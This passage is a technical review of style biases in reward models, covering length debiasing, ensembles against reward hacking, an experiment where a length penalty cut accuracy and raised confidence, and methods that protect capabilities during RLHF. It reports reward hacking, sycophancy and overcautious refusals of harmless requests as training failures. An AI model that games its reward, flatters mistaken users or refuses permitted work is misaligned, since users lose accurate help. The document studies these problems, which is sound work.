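Developers can also add training pairs that separate quality from style, or add a loss term that discourages scores from varying with a style feature. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods may not formally guarantee that the bias is gone. They treat a prompt and its answer as generated by hidden variables. Some depend on a measurable style feature $S$, such as length, and the rest, called $Z_C$, are independent of it. They prove that if changes in $S$ affect the style-related variables enough, a model can recover the information in $Z_C$ without mixing in those variables. A reward model that uses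 only $Z_C$ would give the same score if only the style changed.

The theorem guarantees independence from style, but this doesn't ensure that the reward reflects quality. If thorough answers tend to be longer, the method would discard thoroughness along with padding. The theorem also describes an ideal solution, while the practical method uses an approximation (variational inference) to estimate the hidden variables. Ng and colleagues report that the method produced more robust reward models on synthetic and real data.

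A second theorem applies when nobody has identified the style feature in advance. The method compares several raters and keeps only the variables that influence all of them. If one rater likes bullet points and another doesn't care about them, the method discards bullet points. But the proof requires that no spurious feature influences every rater. If they all favour longer answers, the method will treat length as part of what people really value.

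### Ensembles and averages

Several reward models may make fewer mistakes together than one does alone. Suppose each model's score for an answer is its true quality $q$, plus a bias $b$ that all the models share, plus an error $e_i$ of its own. The average of $k$ models is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i = q + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i .$$

Averaging four models with independent errors halves the typical size of the last term but doesn't change $b$. If every model gives long answers a bonus of 0.8 points, the average does too.

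A more cautious rule uses the lowest of the scores, which stops a policy from exploiting a mistake that only one model makes. Like averaging, it doesn't help when the models share a mistake. If four models give a padded wrong answer 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, and a short correct one 1.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.0, the wrong answer scores higher on both the average and the minimum.

*ODIN* cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. It also cites work by Ramé and colleagues that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, whereas an ensemble has to run all its members. Parameter averaging differs from averaging scores, but it has no obvious way to remove a bias that every model learned.

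Reward models often share biases because they learn from the same preference data or start from the same language model. Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI judge supplies the labels, the reward also inherits the judge's blind spots. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged one, so an ensemble of them would very likely do the same. The models' length biases on GSM8K differed in direction, so combining DeBERTa with a newer model might cancel some of the error. That would work only if the chosen models happened to have opposing biases, and a developer would have to measure each model's bias to find out.

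## Tests of whether removing one style bias strengthens another

Most corrections for style bias target a single feature, usually length. A reward model with a length correction may still score confident or flattering answers too highly, and training could then make the policy produce more of them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They ran a training experiment that seems to show it, and they argue that the usual tests of reward models can't detect it.

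### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat prompts, using one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then gave the models 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, each model gave its answer and the probability that the answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers. They also measured how often the models dropped a correct answer when the user questioned it.

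| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

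The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth and lowered TriviaQA scores by 15 points, while MMLU scores held steady. The size of the TriviaQA loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 41% score runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, most of that width must come from differences between the four runs. The 4-point loss under the weaker penalty could be due to chance. Sycophancy showed no consistent trend.

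The runs without a penalty are a good control, which most of the warmth and DPO experiments lacked. They used the same starting model, prompts, reward model and number of steps as the runs with a penalty, so the penalty, which was intended as a fix, must have caused the loss. Ordinary RLHF left accuracy and confidence unchanged.

That is only mildly reassuring about ordinary RLHF, because there was little length bias to correct. Training lasted 600 steps and cut answers off at 256 tokens, and without a penalty they grew by only 12 tokens on average. Both penalties pushed answers below their original length. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can make a model less accurate, but a milder one that only cancels the lengthening might do no harm.

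### Why accuracy might have fallen

Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty redirected training towards confident wording. Hedges add length, and at its highest setting the penalty took 0.8 points off an answer for the ten tokens of "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Dropping hedges is an easy way to raise the score because it avoids both this deduction and the one reward models already tend to make for expressing doubt.

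This explains a rise in confidence better than a fall in accuracy, because removing a hedge doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't check whether the reward model gave a larger bonus for confidence on the new models' answers, which would be a more direct test of their explanation.

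The loss of accuracy probably has little to do with shorter answers leaving the model less room to reason, because trivia questions seldom need written working. Less room to reason would be a serious concern in mathematics. The model might also have learned to save words by declining to answer, which would earn no marks. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals. They consider this explanation unlikely, partly because rescaling the confidence scores could not undo the loss of accuracy, but that doesn't rule it out.

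The penalty may also have outweighed the reward model's scores. At the highest setting, a 50-token difference in length changes the penalty by 4 points. If the reward model's own scores usually differ by less than that, GRPO would mostly have selected for brevity, and little would have kept other abilities from drifting. Applying an equally strong penalty to an irrelevant feature would show whether the harm is specific to penalizing length or whether any strong penalty does similar harm.

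The experiment used one small policy, one reward model, one set of prompts and one form of penalty. It didn't test mathematics or coding, or measure whether answers to ordinary chat prompts, the kind used in training, got better or worse.

### A bias measured on one set of answers

Developers usually measure a reward model's bias on a fixed set of answers and correct the reward until the bias disappears on that set. Checking the same answers again will therefore find no bias. But the trained policy writes different answers, in which length may correlate differently with confidence or accuracy.

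Lamparth and colleagues classify the effects of a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious style feature changed other than the one the correction targeted.

| True quality | Other style features unchanged | Another style feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Success with side effects |
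| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

With TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality, these results put the strongest length penalty in the bottom right cell. If confidence had not risen, the same loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection. Because confidence rose only slightly, the experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that substitution caused the harm.

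### Why a fixed test can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success, success with side effects, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

An example with two style features shows why. Let $L$ be an answer's length, $C$ its confidence and $Q$ its true quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The original reward is $L + C + Q$, and the correction removes $L$, leaving $C + Q$. If the features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, and $C$ and $Q$ are uncorrelated there, the exact solution to the RLHF objective implies that the correction changes average confidence and quality by

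$$\Delta C = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta Q = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in those answers. A reward for length also promotes whatever tends to accompany length, and the correction takes that push away. The table applies the same correction to four starting models, with $\beta = 1$.

| Starting model | $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
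|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Suppose a developer tests the corrected reward on a benchmark of answers from other sources. Any score calculated from those answers, the two rewards and the true quality labels will be the same whichever model the developer plans to train. The training outcomes differ because of correlations in the starting model's own answers, which the benchmark does not measure.

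The published proof uses nearly the same construction, but with a positive correlation between length and the second style feature. The correction then weakens the second feature, and this still counts as substitution because the definition covers a change in either direction. A case of "substitution" therefore need not involve a second bias getting stronger.

The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Xueru Wen and colleagues in which reward model accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 with results from PPO. The proof also applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from that model and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate the effect of training by reweighting them by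 $\exp(r/\beta)$. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

The choice of test set also matters because developers often use it to calculate the size of the correction. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward rose with both the target feature and its square. Changing only that feature's average in the test set changed the outcome from a success with side effects to harmful substitution.

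### What extra measurement is enough

A developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other style features in answers from both trained policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are sufficient for both DPO and RLHF. The result is close to true by definition, because the measurements define the outcomes.

The proof relies on demanding assumptions. Rewards and features must stay within bounds, no feature may duplicate another, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Real text meets the last condition only roughly, since a ten-word answer cannot contain twenty bullet points. Someone must also decide which features are spurious and find a way to measure true quality. Without an answer key, a judge biased toward confident answers could count harmful substitution as success.

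The method compares averages, so it would miss a correction that made half the answers more confident and the other half less. It also covers only the features that the developer thought to measure, which could matter in practice. Zifan Wang and colleagues, whose audit Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that the same Skywork reward model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and made-up supporting details.

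Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, on at least two starting models from different families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, they suggest applying only part of the correction. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction was too large. If no partial correction helps, the correction has probably removed useful information about quality.

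### Re-tests of two published corrections

The re-tests covered Huang and colleagues' length regression and the method from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a verbosity direction inside the reward model. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and five reward models each selected the answers they scored highest, with and without the corrections.

The table shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. The win rates, which use AlpacaEval's length control, compare the answers picked with a correction to those picked without it, so 50% means no change.

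| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, regression | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, regression | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
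| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the answers to all prompts, which is the usual measure, the regression cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-$n$ selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and there the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. All three Skywork models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

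On GSM8K the regression had the opposite effect, and all five reward models then tended to give higher scores to longer solutions to the same problem. For AllenAI's model, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.03 to 0.15, which fits the earlier suggestion that its accuracy fell by 3.6 points because the regression gave padded solutions a bonus. However, Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.11 with no loss of accuracy.

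Even the correlation within prompts predicts win rates poorly. Removing the verbosity direction brought the correlation close to zero for AllenAI's model but produced the lowest win rate in the table. The regression gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest length preference in the table, but its win rate rose.

These results show that a correction can pass its own check and still make selection worse. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence or any other style feature in these tests, so the results can't show that a second bias took over. The win rates are all fairly close to 50%. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the regression, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the rival method and ran the regression at one standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. In Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments, the regression raised win rates and reduced the loss on standard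 benchmarks.

### A survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the same evidence in 30 papers on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough to show that its method worked without side effects. Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the re-tests above. Twelve papers reported better results from the trained or selected answers but didn't track enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on quality. No paper measured how confident the trained policy had become.

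This is a demanding standard, and a correction that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. The survey is more informative where it re-examines particular results. Park and colleagues reported that their length penalty for DPO didn't significantly change win rates. But at one setting on the Reddit summaries, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% with one penalty and 44% with another. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might not repeat it.

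*ODIN*, which trains separate outputs for quality and length, also did less well when other researchers tried it. In a test by Bu and colleagues, a policy trained with *ODIN* won 28% and lost 31% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model. In a test by Kim and colleagues, the *ODIN* policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12%, against 19% for the ordinary policy. But the *ODIN* policy in that test also did worse than the model had before RLHF, so the attempt may have gone wrong.

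Bu and colleagues also trained a reward model on data balanced for length. The resulting policy lost to the ordinary one by 45% to 25%, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model before RLHF. Nobody measured the other style features, so this result could be due to overcorrection for length or to another style bias growing stronger.

### The link between length and sycophancy

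Removing a bias toward one feature can affect a bias toward another only if the two features are connected. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a connection between length and sycophancy in an existing dataset of 14,375 responses from eight models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The analysis used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault.

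Responses that an AI judge classed as endorsing the post author's behaviour were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A plausible reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. If so, a length penalty would give sycophantic answers a small advantage.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. In a separate query, the models had also given a one-word verdict on each post. Responses from models that cleared the post's author in that query were only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. The two measures agreed on 72% of responses.

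Other evidence suggests the opposite, that strengthening one bias can strengthen another. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more sycophantic, and that training for sycophancy made answers longer. A length penalty might therefore reduce sycophancy. It had no clear effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment, but the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when questioned, which left limited room for sycophancy to increase.

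### Related results from other researchers

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the GRPO experiment yet. One should take fairly little work or compute, since the code is public and the models are small enough for a single GPU.

The closest independent evidence is a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues describe. Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty during PPO training of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem appeared to be overcautious refusals, which the penalty didn't discourage. But they illustrated the refusals with examples and didn't compare how often models refused with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

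A similar problem can arise in a reward model before any policy training. George Wang and colleagues reweighted preference data to reduce style bias and retrained a reward model on it. The model's accuracy on one group of safety questions in *RM-Bench* fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful reply was better than a short refusal. The new weights gave those pairs less influence, so the reward model favoured brief refusals even when the request was harmless.

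## Methods that protect capability during training

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and limit what training changes in the model. Researchers designed most of these methods to keep a model from losing old skills while it learns something new, and tested them mainly on general preference data, safety training or the teaching of new facts. Only tests of the KL penalty have tracked a style feature (length) as it grew, so the case for using the other methods in style training is mostly extrapolation.

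### What the KL penalty can't prevent

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not repair the reward. In the length experiments, a stronger penalty shortened answers but also held back every other change.

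The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. If these are all requests for personal advice, a change in how the model does algebra incurs no penalty. When the InstructGPT team raised the penalty to 100 times its default on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, reading comprehension still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. Measuring the distance from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

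Some developers periodically reset the reference, replacing it with the current policy. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, each stage of training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $k$ stages should produce the same policy as one stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found in experiments that the two approaches reached similar scores on the reward model, but resetting gave a significantly higher true reward. The result therefore depends on the path that training takes as well as the strength of the penalty.

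Some recent large-scale reinforcement learning runs have dropped the KL penalty. But one prominent example used rule-based rewards for reasoning, and a model can probably gain less from style under those rewards than under a preference-trained reward model.

### Keeping useful text likely

The InstructGPT team had more success with mixing pretraining text into RLHF. They added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for giving this text a high probability:

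$$\text{average reward} - \text{KL penalty} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

When the largest model was tested with worked examples, this method raised its SQuADv2 score from 52.0 to 69.9, which matched GPT-3. Its DROP score rose from 27.8 to 33.3 and its French-to-English translation score from 26.6 to 36.8, both still about 2 to 3 points below GPT-3. Raters' preferences changed little.

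Factual accuracy, however, declined. The share of TruthfulQA answers counted as true fell from 76% to 71% with the standard prompt, and from 94% to 61% with a prompt that also told the model to decline unless it was certain. One possible reason is that pretraining text repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about.

In DPO, developers can add a similar term for the chosen answers to counter likelihood displacement, in which even these answers become less likely. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a similar result: DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers while making human-written answers less likely. The corrected loss is

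$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x).$$

In the earlier example of displacement, training cut the chosen answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected one's from 0.20 to 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, these changes lower the DPO loss by about 0.11. But the new term adds $0.69\lambda$, so the total loss rises if $\lambda$ is above about 0.16. Training can still lower the loss by making only the rejected answer less likely.

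The term protects the chosen answers but doesn't protect the model's other skills. Yuan's experiment included such a term, and routing accuracy still fell by 30 points. If the chosen answers are wordy, the term also trains the model to write wordy answers.

### Averaging the model before and after training

Another option is to undo part of the training afterwards. If $\theta_0$ contains the model's parameters before RLHF and $\theta$ those after it, weight averaging uses

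$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta .$$

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the loss on old tasks is lowest at $\theta_0$, the loss on the new task is lowest at $\theta$, and each grows with the square of the distance from its minimum. The model halfway between $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ has three quarters of the improvement on the new task and a quarter of the damage to the old ones.

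In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers with the highest rewards. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse, while common-sense reasoning improved and then declined.

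Averaging gave a better balance between reward and old skills than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and penalties on parameter changes. In PPO training, it also did better than a KL penalty at each of three strengths. Mixing in pretraining text worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for common-sense questions and translation. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, the mix included only about 0.03% of the model's original pretraining data.

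Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces the tax without lowering the reward. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made, which is surprisingly little if the reward does not fall. They also developed a version with different ratios for different layers. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained model, from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. None of their tests involved writing code, and DROP was the closest to mathematics.

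Later results are mixed. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version can restore calibration while keeping or improving accuracy, which is relevant to training that makes models sound too confident. But in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), Prashant, Zhu and colleagues taught models facts about invented authors, and averaging preserved general skills less well than ordinary SFT. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen3-4B's mean score on four general tests by 9.6 points, while averaging lowered it by 15.7. For Llama-3-8B, the losses were 9.0 and 20.2 points. They chose each method's settings by how well the model learned the new facts, which may have favoured versions of averaging that did little to protect old skills.

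### Removing the harmful part of each update

Orthogonal gradient projection intervenes at every training step. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The method measures the gradient of the loss on a small sample of general tasks. It then removes from the training gradient $g$ any part that lies along that direction. If $u$ is the general-task direction, scaled to length 1, the new gradient is

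$$\tilde g = g - (g \cdot u)\,u .$$

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient of the loss for a new style is $g = (1, -2)$, and the gradient of the arithmetic loss is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. An ordinary gradient descent step of size 0.1 changes the parameters by $(-0.1, 0.2)$. To a first approximation, this lowers the style loss by 0.50 but raises the arithmetic loss by $-0.06 + 0.16 = 0.10$.

Since $g \cdot u = -1$, the corrected gradient is $(1, -2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, -1.2)$. The step becomes $(-0.16, 0.12)$, which changes the arithmetic loss by $-0.096 + 0.096 = 0$ and lowers the style loss by 0.40, or 80% of the reduction from the ordinary step. If $g \cdot u$ had been positive, the ordinary step would have improved arithmetic, and the projection would have removed that improvement.

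Sun and colleagues tested the method on safety training. The table shows their DPO results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 0.3 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
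| DPO, then weight averaging | 73.2 | 1.3 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO mixed with general data | 57.3 | 2.6 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 85.9 | 3.1 | 71.6 | 63.8 |

All three methods recovered most of the loss in instruction following. They differed more in how much safety the model learned. Projection kept about 70% of the gain on StrongReject and averaging kept about 40%, while mixing in 10,000 general examples kept almost none.

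The summary figures are less informative. Sun and colleagues report that projection raised the average gain for Qwen2.5-7B from 34.0% to 42.7% after SFT followed by DPO. That figure averages relative changes on ten tests, and about 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, where the model scored 3.0% with projection and 0.5% without it.

The method protects only what the sample represents. Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.9% when the sample contained only examples of helpful answers, and 3.4% when it also included examples about truthfulness. The gradients also go out of date as the model changes. When the researchers measured them only once, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.5%, about the same as with no protection. A developer worried about coding ability would need to include code in the sample. The ten main tests didn't cover code.

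### Choosing preference pairs that do less harm

Some preference pairs may damage a model's existing skills more than others. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) ranks pairs before DPO by three warning signs: a large difference between the probabilities the starting model gives the two answers, averaged per token; a large difference in their length; and vocabulary similar to that of general test questions.

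The second warning sign bears directly on style. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average changes in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected answers since the start of training. The margin that DPO tries to increase is then

$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the two changes, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100 and every token's log-probability rises by 0.01, the margin grows by 2. DPO counts this as progress, although the model has gained no preference for the chosen answer's words.

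Kim and colleagues divided a set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences into five equal groups by length difference and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. They measured forgetting as the average drop in score on MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a test of science reasoning. Training on the group with the smallest length differences lowered the average by 0.4 points, while training on the group with the largest lowered it by 2.2. Both groups improved preference prediction by similar amounts (3.2 and 3.1 points).

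This is some of the closest evidence linking a style feature of preference data to worse performance on a set of tests that includes coding and mathematics. But the score counted length differences in both directions, so it doesn't isolate a preference for longer answers. The groups could also have differed in topic, quality and total length.

The full method keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. On the harmlessness data, it gave these results:

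| Training data | Llama: forgetting | Llama: preference gain | Qwen: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.4 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| Random 5% | 1.1 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Selected 5% | 0.9 | 10.8 | 0.1 |

For Llama, nearly all the reduction in forgetting came from training on less data. Selection mattered more for learning the preferences, and for Qwen it also reduced forgetting further. The preference gain measures how often the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a closely related measure can't establish that a model's written answers have improved.

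### Replaying the model's own answers

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models of about 4 billion parameters each on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs to teach them new facts. The pairs came from either technical documents or recent biomedical articles. The models' scores on five general tests fell by an average of 28.1 points.

The models had started to give short answers to everything. Typical replies to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20, and solutions to MATH-500 problems from 242 to 42. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence and began it with a capital letter. Across 60 trained models, those that gave shorter answers tended to have larger losses on three tests, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84.

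One method has the model answer 9,600 general instructions before training, covering mathematics, code, translation and other tasks. During training, a KL term keeps the model's word-by-word probabilities on those saved answers close to their original values. This cut the average decline to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. The 2.4-point figure treats any improvement as zero, and if gains can offset losses, the decline is about 1.2 points.

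The researchers also varied which text the protection covered. The table gives the average change in each score, in percentage points.

| Protected text | IFEval | MATH-500 | BBH | HumanEval+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | −36.0 | −30.5 | −0.4 |
| The new factual answers | −43.3 | −12.7 | −23.7 | −21.4 | +0.1 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −15.9 | −0.8 |
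| Another source's answers to general instructions | −7.4 | −4.3 | −6.7 | −10.9 | −5.3 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The second row suggests that a KL penalty achieves little when it covers only the training material, although the penalty also applied to about a tenth as much text as in the last row. MMLU scores barely changed without protection because the researchers calculated them from the probabilities of fixed answer options.

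The experiment used imitation and didn't reward brevity, but it is evidence that an accidental change of style can accompany large losses in coding and mathematics. Changes in length don't fully explain the losses, because replaying another source's answers preserved the length of MATH-500 solutions and the score still fell by 4.3 points. The tests resemble the replayed instructions, so replay might not protect other skills.

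Replay could also interfere with an intended change of style, because it trains the model to answer general instructions as it did before. A developer who wants warmer replies to personal problems could match tone to task by replaying only mathematics, coding and factual questions, but Shi, Kou and Zhou didn't test this.

Prashant and colleagues also reduced forgetting during fact training without replay. They made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the current loss, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. Across six combinations of model and task, the total decline fell from 61.9 points to 3.9. Stated confidence still became less reliable, but by less than after ordinary training.

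### What the protection costs

The table compares the main methods. Its figures come from different experiments, so they show the kind of trade-off involved but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Extra data | Extra computation | Effect on intended learning | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | None | Running the reference model | Lower reward if strong | General preferences, including length |
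| Pretraining mix | Pretraining text | About double the training time | Little change in raters' preferences | General preferences |
| Likelihood term in DPO | None | Very little | Not measured separately | Pairs differing in length and content |
| Weight averaging | None | Very little | 24 points less on StrongReject | General preferences, safety, facts |
| Gradient projection | About 200 examples per protected area | 61% more training time | 12 points less on StrongReject | Safety |
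| Preference selection | A sample of general questions | One pass over the data, then much less training | About the same or better | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Replay of own answers | 9,600 prompts | Twice as many sequences per step | About the same | Facts |

Pretraining text is the hardest of these to obtain, because most companies don't publish theirs. Replay avoids that problem by having the model write its own examples. Preference selection has the most direct evidence for style training, because it targets a style feature and was tested on both code and mathematics. It also takes little enough compute to combine with replay.

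### Why sycophancy can survive

A model can become more sycophantic without forgetting anything. After training that rewards agreement, it might agree with a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but still answer "Canberra" when asked neutrally.

A method that protects answers to plain questions can do nothing to stop a model from learning to agree with mistaken users. Replaying plain questions during training would keep "Canberra" likely when a user simply asks for the capital of Australia, but it wouldn't cover a conversation in which the user has the capital wrong. Gradient projection would allow any update that left the loss on plain questions unchanged, including one that made the model more agreeable.

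Weight averaging and the KL penalty are less selective, so they could limit new sycophancy along with other changes, but they can't remove sycophancy already present in the starting model. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the starting model abandoned most of its correct answers when questioned, and a method that perfectly preserved its behaviour would have preserved this too.

A developer could extend the protection by adding conversations in which a user says something incorrect and the reply corrects it. The developer would need to check the replies first, because replaying a model's own sycophantic answers would reinforce the sycophancy. The main benchmarks in the projection, selection and replay experiments don't test sycophancy, so it is unknown how well this would work.
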